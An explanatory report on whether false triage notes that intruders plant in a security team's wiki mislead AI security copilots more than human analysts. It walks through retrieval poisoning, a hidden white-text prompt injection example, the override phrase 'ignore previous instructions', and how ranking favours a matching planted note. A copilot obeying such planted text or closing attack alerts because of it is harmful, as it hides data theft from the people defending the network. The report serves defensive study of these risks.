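# Are Planted Triage Notes More Dangerous to Security Copilots Than to Human Analysts?

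## What is a planted triage note, and what would make it "more dangerous"?

A planted triage note is text that an intruder writes or alters in a security team's own working documents so that warnings about the intrusion look harmless. Analysts rely on these documents when they dismiss warnings. For a long time, an intruder could only hope to fool a person this way. Some teams now also use security copilots, language-model assistants that gather context on a warning and then recommend a verdict or issue one themselves. A copilot can pull in the team's notes automatically. Whether that makes a planted note more dangerous depends on what the notes are for, who reads them and what counts as danger.

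### Alerts that only local knowledge can clear

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates whatever looks wrong. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes it as the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". Some organisations run their own SOC, and others buy the service from a provider that monitors many customers at once. A SOC can be small; the one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois has nine members.

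A SOC works through alerts, which are warnings that a detection tool raises when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a server sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address. Triage is the first look at an alert, after which the analyst either closes it or escalates it for deeper investigation. Closing is the riskier choice. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so dismissing a real attack lets it continue unseen. Closing an alert as harmless when a real attack caused it is called a false closure.

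Most alerts have nothing to do with a successful attack, and often the tool has not malfunctioned either. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the rule matched what its writer intended but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated and vulnerable versions of Java is always right, but many companies run old Java anyway. The interviewee who gave that example also had a customer who sells a piece of furniture called something like a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale triggers an alert for an attack on the database, and the SOC cannot risk switching the rule off.

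In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues classified about 115 million network alerts collected over four years at the Illinois SOC. They found that 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attacks. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because this is one SOC with an unusually open network and the count leaves out alerts from individual machines.

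Benign triggers are hard to judge because the evidence in the alert can look the same whether a colleague or a criminal is behind it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent fourteen months inside a large university's SOC, where two of them worked shifts as analysts and the team built a copilot for the other analysts to try. On 40 of 108 tickets, the copilot's draft verdict was "uncertain". Analysts closed 26 of those as benign, and 15 of the 26 were the same alert, for a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a machine inside a network reachable from outside. Students there run their own devices and set up tunnels all the time. The researchers call this fact, which is not in the logs, "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head".

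Elsewhere the same alert might deserve a very different response. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, last updated July 2025), a joint advisory about a criminal group, lists a comparable tunnelling tool, Ngrok, among the legitimate software the group uses inside victims' networks. According to the advisory, using such tools is not by itself a sign of malice.

### What the notes are for

Knowledge of this kind is often lost when people leave. The university's student analysts stayed for one to two years. MITRE expects turnover at most SOCs and advises them to write down institutional knowledge before people go, and to turn their response steps into standard procedures and playbooks. Sometimes the knowledge never reaches the SOC. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of ICMP traffic, the messages that network devices use to test and report on connections. The networking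 team sat next to the analysts and did not know what the traffic was. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC.

A triage note is any internal text on how the team should treat an alert. The most formal kind is an entry in a runbook or playbook, which sets out steps for a type of alert. Providers with many customers rely on these because each customer wants things done differently, whereas an analyst on a small in-house team can ask a colleague. Wiki pages hold less formal material, such as lists of known scanners and vendors. The least formal kind is a comment on a closed ticket, where an analyst records why an alert was harmless. The next analyst to search for the same address finds the explanation and may treat it as a precedent.

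Genuine notes can look odd to an outsider. *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024), which is about cloud operations engineers rather than security teams, reproduces one of their procedure documents. The steps for one alert include logging in under an administrator's account and deleting the real-time output logs. From a stranger, that would read like advice on hiding evidence. A new analyst therefore cannot tell true notes from false ones by how strange they sound.

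The rest of this report uses one invented note as its example. It is on the SOC's wiki and reads: "Connections from the backup server to this outside address are the vendor's nightly sync. Close." Every night a detection tool raises an alert because the server, which holds copies of all the organisation's data, is sending data to that address. If the note is true, it saves the team a needless investigation each time. But if an intruder wrote it, the address belongs to the intruder, who steals more data each night that the team closes the alert.

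The cover story is plausible. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider has recently sent stolen data to ordinary commercial storage, including Amazon S3, where a real backup might also go. Instead of writing a new note, the intruder might only need to change the address in an existing one, which would keep wording the team already trusts.

### What the intruder must already have

To do any of this, the intruder needs write access to where the notes are stored. A planted note therefore helps someone who has already broken in to stay hidden, rather than giving them a way in. MITRE D3FEND's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the same condition for copilots. The attacker must get the text into the store that the copilot searches, either through access to the victim's systems or by abusing the normal routes by which documents arrive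 there.

How hard it is to plant a note depends on who can edit the wiki. If all staff can, an intruder needs only one stolen account. Scattered Spider gets accounts by phoning help desks and persuading them to reset passwords. If only a few senior analysts can edit the notes, the intruder needs one of their accounts or a way around the restriction.

Intruders read what security teams write. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider searches victims' Slack, Teams and email for talk of the intrusion and joins calls about the response. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2024) records another group, Fox Kitten, going through victims' security environments and Teams messages. But there appears to be no public record of an intruder planting a triage note.

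The nearest known case is a second-hand account from CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence feed, of intruders who got into a victim's security portal and closed the incident reports themselves. This is cruder than planting a note, because the intruder has to come back for every new report, whereas with a planted note the team closes the reports itself. The lack of a known case involving a planted note is weak evidence in either direction. A note that worked would produce closed tickets and nothing to investigate, and an investigator who arrived later would have to think to check the wiki's edit history.

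Reading a team's triage notes also helps an intruder write false ones. Banstola and colleagues declined to release their copilot's code and prompts because these encode the SOC's triage procedure, including the point at which analysts drop a line of inquiry. They write that these details together amount to a map of the organisation's potential blind spots. An intruder who has read the notes has much the same map and knows how a believable note sounds.

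### False facts and hidden instructions

Text planted for a copilot can contain false or misleading information, or it can be a prompt injection, meaning text written so that the model treats it as a command. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry on tampering with the documents that an AI system searches for its answers, covers both.

In the running example, the false fact is that the address belongs to the vendor. A hidden instruction would be an extra line, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to mark all alerts from the backup server as benign. A human analyst would either miss that line or see it and immediately realise something was wrong. Only the false fact can fool both a person and a model, so it is the main subject here.

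The note's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it contains a false fact or a hidden instruction. Honest triage notes are full of instructions ("close", "ignore on Sundays"), and the example ends with one. A false fact gives a reason, which any reader could check by calling the vendor or looking up who owns the address, whereas a hidden instruction gives no reason and works only if the model obeys text it should have treated as data.

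This matters for defence because a filter that looks for text addressed to an AI will not flag a sentence about a nightly sync. There is also some evidence that a plausible story works better than an explicit instruction. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of models that triage alerts, reports that fixed strings such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely changed a verdict, while an attacker who kept retrying with a cover story did much better. Those attackers wrote in the alert's data fields rather than the team's notes, so the result applies to planted notes only by analogy. An intruder could put both a false fact and a hidden instruction in one note, but the instruction would add a risk of discovery.

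### Three readers

The simplest reader is an analyst alone, who opens the alert, looks through logs and perhaps the wiki, and decides.

A copilot that closes alerts itself takes the analyst's place on those alerts. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, for example, examined every alert that the detection system passed on and closed about 90% of those with no attack behind them. It also closed a good share of the alerts from real attacks, so some attacks disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

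An analyst who reviews a copilot's recommendation, as in the university SOC, falls between these cases. The copilot there could look things up but could not close a ticket or change anything in the SOC's systems. It drafted a report with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots of the evidence, and the analyst edited the draft and took responsibility for the outcome. Such an analyst may read the planted note itself or only the copilot's sentence that the connection matches a known vendor sync.

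The university's copilot had no library of notes to search. Its tools reached tickets, logs, device records and outside reputation services, which partly explains why it could not reach a verdict on the student tunnels. Analysts could give it local knowledge through standing instructions. The obvious next step is to give a copilot like this the team's notes, which would make it hedge less on benign triggers but also leave it vulnerable to any note an intruder had planted.

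### What "more dangerous" means

A planted note is more dangerous to one kind of reader than to another if it leads to more false closures that nobody corrects in time. The number of such closures depends on four quantities.

The first is the number of alerts the note covers. A note about one address may cover a single alert a night, while a note that excuses everything the backup server does could cover far more. The encounter rate is how often the reader sees the note while triaging one of those alerts. The acceptance rate is how often a reader who sees the note believes it. The catch rate is how often somebody finds the resulting mistake soon enough to matter, which in the example means before the data has gone. The note is more dangerous when any of the first three is higher or the catch rate is lower.

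None of these settles the comparison on its own. A copilot that is harder to fool than a person could still wrongly close more alerts if it read the note on every alert and the person seldom opened the wiki. An easily fooled copilot could do less harm than a careful analyst working alone if someone checked its closures well and quickly.

Only closures caused by the note should count toward its danger. Tired analysts close real attacks even without a planted note, and so do models. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed many attack cases in which the attacker had added no text. The right comparison is between what an analyst or model does with the note and what the same analyst or model would have done without it.

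Counting false closures per planted note leaves out how often intruders plant notes. If copilots make the trick more rewarding, intruders may plant more notes, even if each does no more damage than before. This count also weights all false closures equally, although missing a theft of the backups is worse than missing a minor infection.

No published experiment appears to have tested human analysts and a copilot on the same planted note. The evidence for each rate comes from separate studies with different tasks, people and models, and hardly any of them involved triage notes. A small difference between a human rate from one study and a model rate from another therefore means very little, though a very large difference might still be meaningful.

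## How do human analysts come to close alerts on the word of a note?

Field studies of human triage broadly agree that analysts close most familiar alerts from memory or after a quick look, and that they are usually right to. The studies also suggest that many analysts cannot give the correct reason for a verdict they got right, and a confident sentence on a wiki could easily supply one, true or false. It is less clear whether analysts open the wiki often enough for a false sentence there to do much harm.

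### Almost every alert has an innocent explanation

Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed people working in SOCs and got 20 replies. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raised alerts when nothing relevant to security had happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. In the interviews, a lead analyst estimated that 99% of alerts were false positives, which gave the paper its title. That figure is one person's impression, and the researchers concluded that most of these false positives were benign triggers. They recruited through their own contacts, mainly in Britain, and recorded what analysts said about their work rather than watching them do it.

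Yang and colleagues had access to the alerts themselves. Of the 115 million, they sorted by cause the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022, and they report that 49% of those were benign triggers. About 25,000 alerts a day came in over that period. Automatic blocking handled 45% of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

The SOC's records often didn't explain these alerts. To identify the benign ones, the researchers and two SOC analysts had to list addresses whose alerts the team could ignore and ask users and administrators about other cases. They also found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts for no recorded reason. Some belonged to web crawlers, and others to legitimate scanners that another department or a member of the SOC had set up without documenting them properly. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days,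 was a scanner that someone in the SOC had built to test the blocking system. Nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained.

Analysts in a workplace like this learn that strange traffic often comes from a colleague who forgot to mention it. When a note turns up late and explains the traffic, they are relieved and not especially surprised.

Handling thousands of alerts that lead nowhere also causes alert fatigue, a dulling of attention that makes analysts slower to respond and less inclined to believe the next alert. Alahmadi and colleagues open their paper with a possible example, the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action. The researchers suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but this is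 a guess.

Their interviewees also said they lose respect for alerts because many commercial tools give only a short, generic description and keep the logic behind the alert secret. The analyst has to work out what triggered the alert, and a colleague's note at least offers an explanation.

Not everyone accepts that false alarms are the main trouble. Kokulu and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 SOC members who, according to Yang and colleagues' summary, complained about the volume of unfiltered alerts but were not worried about false positives. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a false positive. An analyst who thinks of a benign trigger as the tool doing its job can say that false positives are no great problem and still spend most of the day clearing benign triggers. That doesn't explain everything, since Alahmadi and colleagues' survey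 asked about alerts with no security event behind them and most respondents still said these were frequent. Later researchers also disagree about what the 2019 study found, and some cite it as evidence that high false-positive rates are a problem.

If Kokulu and colleagues are right, fatigue explains less of what happens in triage than researchers usually assume. Familiarity would still matter, because analysts can judge an alert by feel even when they have only six cases to review.

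### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave six cases to 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe. The cases came from alerts the SOC had handled some weeks earlier, long enough that the researchers expected nobody to remember them. The analysts had their usual tools, including the asset database, which lists the organisation's machines with their roles and owners. They had 30 minutes for all six cases and could not talk to each other or use AI. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why.

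The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions (83%) right. In 22 of those 60 they also gave the true cause, in 35 their explanation was wrong or too vague to be useful, and in three they gave none. The paper reports that 39% of explanations were correct, which matches 22 of the 57 explanations given with a right decision.

| What lay behind the alert | Right verdicts (of 12) | Right explanations (of 12) |
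|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Real attack: blocked contact with a malware control server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi connection problems | 9 | 3 |
| Real attack: malicious script, quarantined | 10 | 4 |

(The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the total in the paper. The difference changes nothing here.)

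The scan case shows how much a single record can help an analyst close an alert. A machine inside the network had been probing other machines' ports, which produced 15 alerts and about 2,000 log entries in four hours. An intruder who had just broken in would do much the same to find out what else was on the network. But the asset database listed the machine as the server that runs Nessus, a common program for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers rated the case trivial for an analyst who knew the server's role, but thought one who didn't would need to investigate properly. All 12 analysts closed it correctly. The eight who could explain it used the database entry and an identifier belonging to the scanner.

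Those eight therefore had two pieces of evidence, and to fool them an intruder would have needed both a false entry in the database and a way to imitate the scanner. An analyst who checked only the database would have missed a false entry. Similarly, an analyst who reads only the backup-server note would consider the alert settled, though looking up who owns the outside address might not support the note.

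The developer case is more worrying. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say that it came from tests that a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Some told the researchers that the traffic had felt normal. One analyst wrote that somebody was downloading Ubuntu, a free operating system. Analysts in this SOC should treat such a download as suspicious because it can hide malicious activity, so that reason should have led to the opposite verdict.

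The researchers conclude that intuition and experience drive many of these decisions, though they acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and written it down badly. Marking the free-text answers also took some judgment. The three markers agreed on 82% at first, and one of them would have rejected the only accepted explanation in the developer case. The researchers picked the cases by hand, and most participants said they had too little time. The exact percentages should not be given much weight, since the study covered 12 people from one SOC, but the gap between verdicts and reasons is probably too wide to be an accident of the marking.

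The study bears on planted notes because an analyst who can't say why an alert is harmless has little to check a note against. If the traffic already feels normal and the wiki supplies a reason, nothing in the note conflicts with what the analyst expects. This is an inference, because every record in the study was accurate, and the study can't show what the analysts would have done with a false one.

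The two real attacks give a rough idea of how often these analysts made a false closure without a misleading note. Of 24 decisions, 19 were right, four were wrong and one was left blank. Three of the four mistakes were about the control server.

### What first-line analysts look at

Many SOCs divide analysts into tiers. Tier-1 analysts, usually junior, look at each alert first and decide whether to pass it to someone more senior. They often rely on tacit knowledge, also called tribal knowledge, which people use without having written it down and sometimes can't put into words. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said they relied on it more than half the time.

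Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, tested what happens when analysts have little else to go on. They worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven that hires interns from a university's security programme as its tier-1 analysts. Ten interns each judged 80 alerts. Most of the alerts came from a customer's network, and 22 came from recordings of malware infections that the researchers replayed into the SOC's sensors. Five interns had learned a fixed process for checking whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, what the logs and the affected machine showed, and whether there was evidence of an attack. The other five had only the SOC's ordinary training.

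The interns without the process wrongly dismissed 15 of 44 attack alerts (34%), while those with it dismissed five of 44 (11%). On harmless alerts, both groups were right about 95% of the time. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the first five recruits got the process and the next five did not. A single senior analyst also decided which answers were correct, and all the attacks were malware infections. Still, the difference on attack alerts is large, and the interns' written reasons help to explain it. Those without the process tended to dismiss an alert after looking at one thing.

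In one case, an intern dismissed an alert about traffic to a server controlling known malware because the connection had only 10 packets, remarking that the count was "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert. The researchers later learned that analysts used 50 as a cut-off for a different attack, in which someone tries many passwords to find the right one. The intern was applying it to every alert, regardless of its original purpose.

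Another alert relied on JA3, a way of fingerprinting encrypted connections that also often matches innocent software. Two interns who had seen many false positives from JA3 alerts wrongly dismissed it. An intern using the process had the same prejudice and wrote, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us." That intern escalated the alert anyway because of the other evidence.

Both beliefs were shorthand for something that had once been true, and nobody had planted them. Both led analysts to close alerts from an attack. They are the closest thing in these studies to a false triage note, but they were in people's heads, where an intruder can't edit them.

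A second study at the same SOC, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* by Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, looked at how interns investigate when left to themselves. Five interns with about three months' experience thought aloud while working through a total of 400 investigations, again with replayed attacks among the alerts. The researchers recorded their screens and speech, then coded what information each intern used and where it came from.

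In 97% of investigations the interns looked at the context, such as logs and details of the machine, but they considered related or earlier alerts in only 48%. In 22% they relied on what they remembered, or thought they remembered, about such alerts, with remarks like "which happens quite often". In the 400 investigations, the researchers saw an analyst search the system for how often an alert had fired before only once.

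Thinking aloud may change how people work, and interns in one SOC are not typical of all analysts. The two Eindhoven studies also share a workplace and a similar set of alerts, so neither independently confirms the other. But together they measured what analysts actually consult, which interviews can't do.

### From "we know this one" to a closed ticket

These findings suggest how analysts go from believing something about an alert to closing it without new evidence. The backup-server example shows the steps, first with an honest note.

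The alert fires for the first time, and an analyst doesn't recognise the outside address. She rings the team that runs the backups, who tell her that the vendor copies data there every night. She closes this first alert on the basis of that check and writes the note.

The alert fires again the next night, and the one after. She sensibly stops making the phone call, since it would produce the same answer each time. After a few weeks she recognises the alert by its name and closes it without looking at the address. The JA3 case had reached this stage, where a run of harmless alerts had become a rule that such alerts were never interesting.

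Then the analyst who wrote the note leaves. The Eindhoven interns stay for four to six months because their contracts follow the university's timetable. At Moosmann and colleagues' SOC, nobody had been an analyst for more than three years, and four of the 12 had done the job for less than six months. Her successor can read her instruction but doesn't know about the phone call, so he can't tell whether she spoke to the vendor, guessed, or copied the line from somewhere else. Notes also go out of date, and Kersten and colleagues' 2023 paper lists poor maintenance among the known problems with playbooks.

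Her successor is also in a hurry. Alahmadi and colleagues report that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, time pressure led analysts to fix on the first sign they found. Reading the note takes a few seconds, while finding someone at the vendor at two in the morning could take the rest of the shift. But analysts aren't always under pressure to close alerts. Interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts there tend to report too much, because they fear looking incompetent or the fines that can follow a failure.

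Finally, each closure becomes evidence for the next one. Analysts following the process that worked so well in Eindhoven check how the SOC handled the same alert before, and treat earlier dismissals as a sign that the new alert may be false too. This is sound if the earlier analysts checked for themselves. But if they all relied on the note, a month of closed tickets contains one piece of evidence repeated thirty times, and a newcomer can't easily tell.

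An honest note starts with a phone call, but an intruder who plants a note can skip that step. By the time a successor reads an honest note, it shows no trace of the call, so a planted note looks the same. The intruder then needs only the habits that lead analysts to accept honest notes.

Researchers have observed parts of this sequence in different SOCs, some by recording analysts at work and others only through interviews. Nobody seems to have followed a single note, true or false, from its writing to the alerts closed because of it. The whole sequence is therefore plausible but unmeasured, as is the idea that fatigue, turnover and haste add to one another. Some teams also turn the note into a rule that suppresses the alert, so analysts no longer see it.

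### What might make an analyst doubt the note

The simplest protection against a planted note is that the analyst never finds it. Two studies offer some indirect evidence on this. The Eindhoven interns made one history search in 400 investigations, which suggests that they seldom looked for precedents. Moosmann and colleagues' analysts complained afterwards of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they could not find it in the time they had. Neither study counted visits to a wiki, however, and analysts' own accounts suggest that they look things up more than this. In Moosmann and colleagues' questionnaire, 71% said that when unsure they did their own research, including comparing the case with playbooks.

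This protection is also fragile. After their first study, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues added a panel to the SOC's main screen that let analysts call up an alert's history with one click. Four new interns used it for 36 investigations and considered related or earlier alerts in 89% of them, compared with 48% before. The study tracked what the interns looked at, not whether their verdicts improved. But analysts had evidently skipped the history largely because it was inconvenient to check, and a modest change to the screen mostly ended that habit. The inconvenience had also kept analysts from seeing true notes, so a SOC would have little reason to bring it back.

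An analyst who never opens the page may still pick up its contents from a colleague who has read the note, or from a trainer when they join. None of the studies traced how beliefs spread this way, though something similar must have passed on the number 50 from one kind of attack to another.

Asking a colleague is the protection analysts mention most. In Moosmann and colleagues' questionnaire, 92% said they did so when unsure, while only 33% said they would open a ticket and pass the case on. A security chief told Alahmadi and colleagues that his in-house SOC was small enough for an analyst to turn round and ask the manager sitting a few feet away. These reports of what people do are not evidence that it works. Moosmann and colleagues deliberately ruled out such conversations, so their results may understate how well analysts do on an ordinary day.

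An analyst who asks a colleague only when unsure won't ask about a good planted note, because the note removes the uncertainty. The colleague may also have read the same page, in which case their answer isn't independent confirmation. It helps more to ask someone outside the SOC who knows the facts directly, such as whoever runs the backups.

One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a case much like the backup example. The team spent time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to another company, then checked whether the two firms did business together and learned that the customer had recently bought the other company. This harmless explanation came from outside the team's notes, so an intruder with access to the wiki could not have planted it.

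Knowing who wrote a note might also help analysts spot a planted one. In a team of nine, people know who looks after the backup alerts, so a note from someone who has never worked on them would look odd. This is only plausible, as none of these studies recorded whether analysts check who wrote a page. Turnover weakens the cue because newcomers don't know the names. An intruder with a stolen account could exploit the cue, since the note would carry a trusted colleague's name.

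The same goes for noticing that a page is new. A note created on Tuesday that explains away an alert first seen on Wednesday should make an analyst curious. The Eindhoven process has analysts check the age of the detection rule behind an alert, because newer rules are often more reliable, but it doesn't have them check the age of the team's own explanations. Age is also a weak signal in a SOC like the one in Illinois, where a true explanation often arrives long after the traffic. And if the intruder changes one address in an old note, the page still looks old unless the analyst opens its edit history.

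A structured process protects people by making them look at more than one thing. In Eindhoven it greatly reduced ordinary mistakes, but its effect against a planted note would depend on where the analyst looks for answers. Analysts following the process check whether the outside address belongs to a known and trusted source, partly because backup traffic is a familiar cause of false alarms. An analyst who checks the wiki gets the intruder's answer. Looking up the address in public records may avoid this, although an intruder who uses an ordinary commercial storage service could pass that check too.

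None of the five studies whose analysts appear here (Alahmadi's, Yang's, Moosmann's and the two from Eindhoven) gave analysts a false note, so we don't know how often these analysts would accept one. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for research on whether SOC staff can explain their decisions, and found only seven field exercises among the user studies, but they weren't looking for planted notes and could have missed a study that used them. The Eindhoven researchers could test this, since they already replay attacks into a working SOC's sensors and would only need to add a false explanation to half of the cases.

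The studies do provide a starting point for such an experiment. Interns without the process dismissed about a third of the attack alerts when nobody was trying to mislead them, so a planted note could make them dismiss at most the other two-thirds. Interns with the process dismissed only about a tenth, so a note that fooled everyone would add more errors in this better-trained group.

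## What changes when a copilot finds the note instead of a person?

A copilot that searches the team's notes automatically can read the backup-server note every time the alert fires. An analyst usually closes a familiar alert from memory and seldom opens the wiki. A copilot therefore probably reads the note more often, but how much more often depends on how it searches and which documents its owners have connected to it.

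### From a wiki page to a verdict

Before any alert, a program copies the wiki's pages, splits them into passages and stores each passage in an index with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes such a system in IT support, where the runbook is a set of text files and each embedding has 1,536 numbers. Once an intruder saves the false note, the program indexes it like any other text.

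When the alert fires, software builds a query from its fields, such as the rule name, the backup server's name and the outside address. Some copilots have the model write the query instead, and it will probably reuse the same names because it has little other information. The search then scores the stored passages against the query and returns the best few. The IT support system passes five to its model, along with instructions to consult the runbook first.

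The model receives the alert, the passages and its instructions as one long text and writes a verdict. If the false note is among the passages, it gives the model an explanation that fits the alert exactly, and the model may well write that the connection matches the vendor's nightly sync and the analyst can close the alert. In the IT support system, the first comment on a ticket typically appears after 36 seconds.

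An analyst finds the note only if she doesn't remember the alert and searches the wiki before asking a colleague. A copilot with automatic retrieval searches even when there is no doubt about the alert.

However, counting how often copilots and analysts read the note exaggerates the difference between them. An analyst who reads the note on Monday and believes it will close Tuesday's alert from memory, so one reading can lead to many false closures. A model with no memory of earlier alerts has to read the note again for each new alert. The copilot helps the intruder most at the start, before any analyst has found the note, and whenever a new analyst joins.

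The copilot also can't ask a colleague unless somebody has given it a way to do so. At the university SOC, the copilot's tools sometimes found nothing about a device or its user, and Banstola and colleagues counted 12 tickets where the analyst added such details by hand.

### Why a matching note ranks high

Many retrieval systems combine two kinds of search. Keyword search counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so an outside address that appears in only one or two passages out of thousands counts heavily. Semantic search compares embeddings, so it can connect "nightly sync" with an alert about a scheduled transfer even though the words differ.

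One way to merge the two lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, use in their experiments. It scores each passage by its position in each list:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{60 + \text{keyword rank}} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{semantic rank}}$$

A note that ranks first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033. A general page about backups that ranks third in the semantic list and fortieth in the keyword list scores about 0.026, so it ranks below the note.

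Both searches score a passage only by how closely it matches the alert, regardless of who wrote it, when, or whether it is true. Genuine notes score well because analysts who want the next person to find a note name the rule, the server and the address. A false note about the same alert contains the same names, so improving the search makes both kinds easier to find. If the software then gives the model the top results as the team's knowledge, it treats them as trustworthy just because they are relevant.

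Sung and colleagues tested the search stage alone, before any model reads the results. They planted documents in two public collections of about 5,200 and 3,600 texts and ran 623 queries. Some planted documents contained only the query, while others also included a malicious instruction or harmless filler. In keyword search, the match with the query accounted for nearly all the damage to the rankings. Semantic search was more sensitive to the added text, but harmless filler changed its rankings too. Search ranks documents mostly by what they are about, so a malicious purpose doesn't make a document stand out.

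An intruder won't know exactly what query a copilot builds, but he knows his own address and which server he is stealing from, and that can be enough to get his note retrieved. On long queries in the larger collection, planted documents that shared only two randomly chosen words with the query reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and those that shared four did so 89.5% of the time. These tests used five planted documents for each query, so a single note would probably reach the top ten less often.

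One defence is to reject any passage that matches the query too closely. Sung and colleagues found that such a filter could remove documents that repeated the whole query, but could also make ordinary searches much less useful. On a SOC's wiki, it might reject the best genuine note first.

### How often planted text comes back

A large document store offers little protection. *CamoDocs* (2026) planted at least ten documents for each of 100 questions in a store of 5.2 million, and the search retrieved more than 92% of the planted documents. Most of the other documents were about something else, so they didn't compete. Sung and colleagues planted one document per query, and their combined search ranked it in the top ten for every query in one collection and for 89% of queries in the other. In both studies, though, the researchers wrote the planted text for queries they already knew.

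In *Poisoned Playbooks*, the closest test to security work, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) planted false write-ups among 8,651 security documents. The AI agents reading them were trying to exploit vulnerabilities, which is attackers' work and very different from triage. Whenever the whole attack succeeded, the planted write-up had ranked at or near the top of the search results. When the attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. The researchers sometimes removed correct write-ups on the same subject, so the planted ones had less competition than they might elsewhere.

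Agents that need several searches to answer a question seem harder to mislead with planted text. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions. For each question, the researchers took a wrong answer that another model had given earlier and had a model write a page supporting it. They put the 641 pages among more than 100,000 clean documents and let the agents search by keyword. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions.

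This figure reflects both how often agents found the planted page and how often they believed it. When the researchers inserted the page directly into an agent's search results, it gave the planted answer to about 80% of questions. If agents believed the page equally often in both tests, the larger model came across it on roughly 29% of questions (22.9 divided by 80). This estimate is rough because an agent that has to find the page itself may see it later and alongside different documents.

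The planted pages also did less damage than a reader might infer from the 22.9% figure. The larger model's accuracy fell about 13 points, from 21.9% to 9.0%, so many of the planted answers must have replaced answers that were already wrong.

The post seems to be the only account of the experiment. Salesforce names Yifei Ming, a research scientist, as an author. The questions and clean documents come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), a benchmark with a fixed collection of web pages that people have checked. According to the *BrowseComp-Plus* website, its creators made it harder by breaking each question into simpler ones and adding the pages that Google returned for those. Many of the clean documents were therefore about nearly the same subject as the planted page.

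### How a wiki differs from the web

A planted note in a SOC's wiki probably faces much less competition of this kind. The wiki may contain three pages that mention the backup server and only one that mentions the outside address. The query is also more predictable, since the same alert produces much the same fields every night, while Salesforce's agents made up new searches as they worked. Both differences suggest that a copilot would encounter a planted note more often than Salesforce's agents encountered the planted pages. But those agents answered barely a fifth of the questions correctly even without planted pages, so they seldom had a correct answer to compare with the false one. A copilot with good logs might have one more often.

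Planting a note on a wiki also requires write access, whereas anyone can publish a web page. Web attackers can also target a few popular pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, show that research agents issue many related queries and, for many common topics, keep returning to the same user-written pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The nearest equivalent on a wiki would be a page that covers many alerts, such as a list of trusted vendors.

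An analyst who checks the copilot's source may still be misled. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a website can recognise an agent's requests and show false content only to the agent, so a person who follows the citation sees a clean page. An ordinary wiki shows everyone the same page, so an analyst who clicks through from the copilot's report will find the false note exactly as quoted and may take that as confirmation. The citation proves that the copilot didn't invent the note, but not that the note is right about the address.

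### When the note doesn't reach the model, or doesn't arrive alone

A planted note has no effect on a copilot that can't search the place where the intruder left it, as was the case at the university SOC. Even in a connected wiki, the copilot can't find the note until the indexing program next runs.

The planted note may also rank too low for the copilot to see it. If the query is vague, or the wiki has many similar notes about the server, other passages may take all five places. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted page may never come up, or may appear in the search results without the part that matters, so its experiments record exactly what the model saw. A test of copilots would need a similar record.

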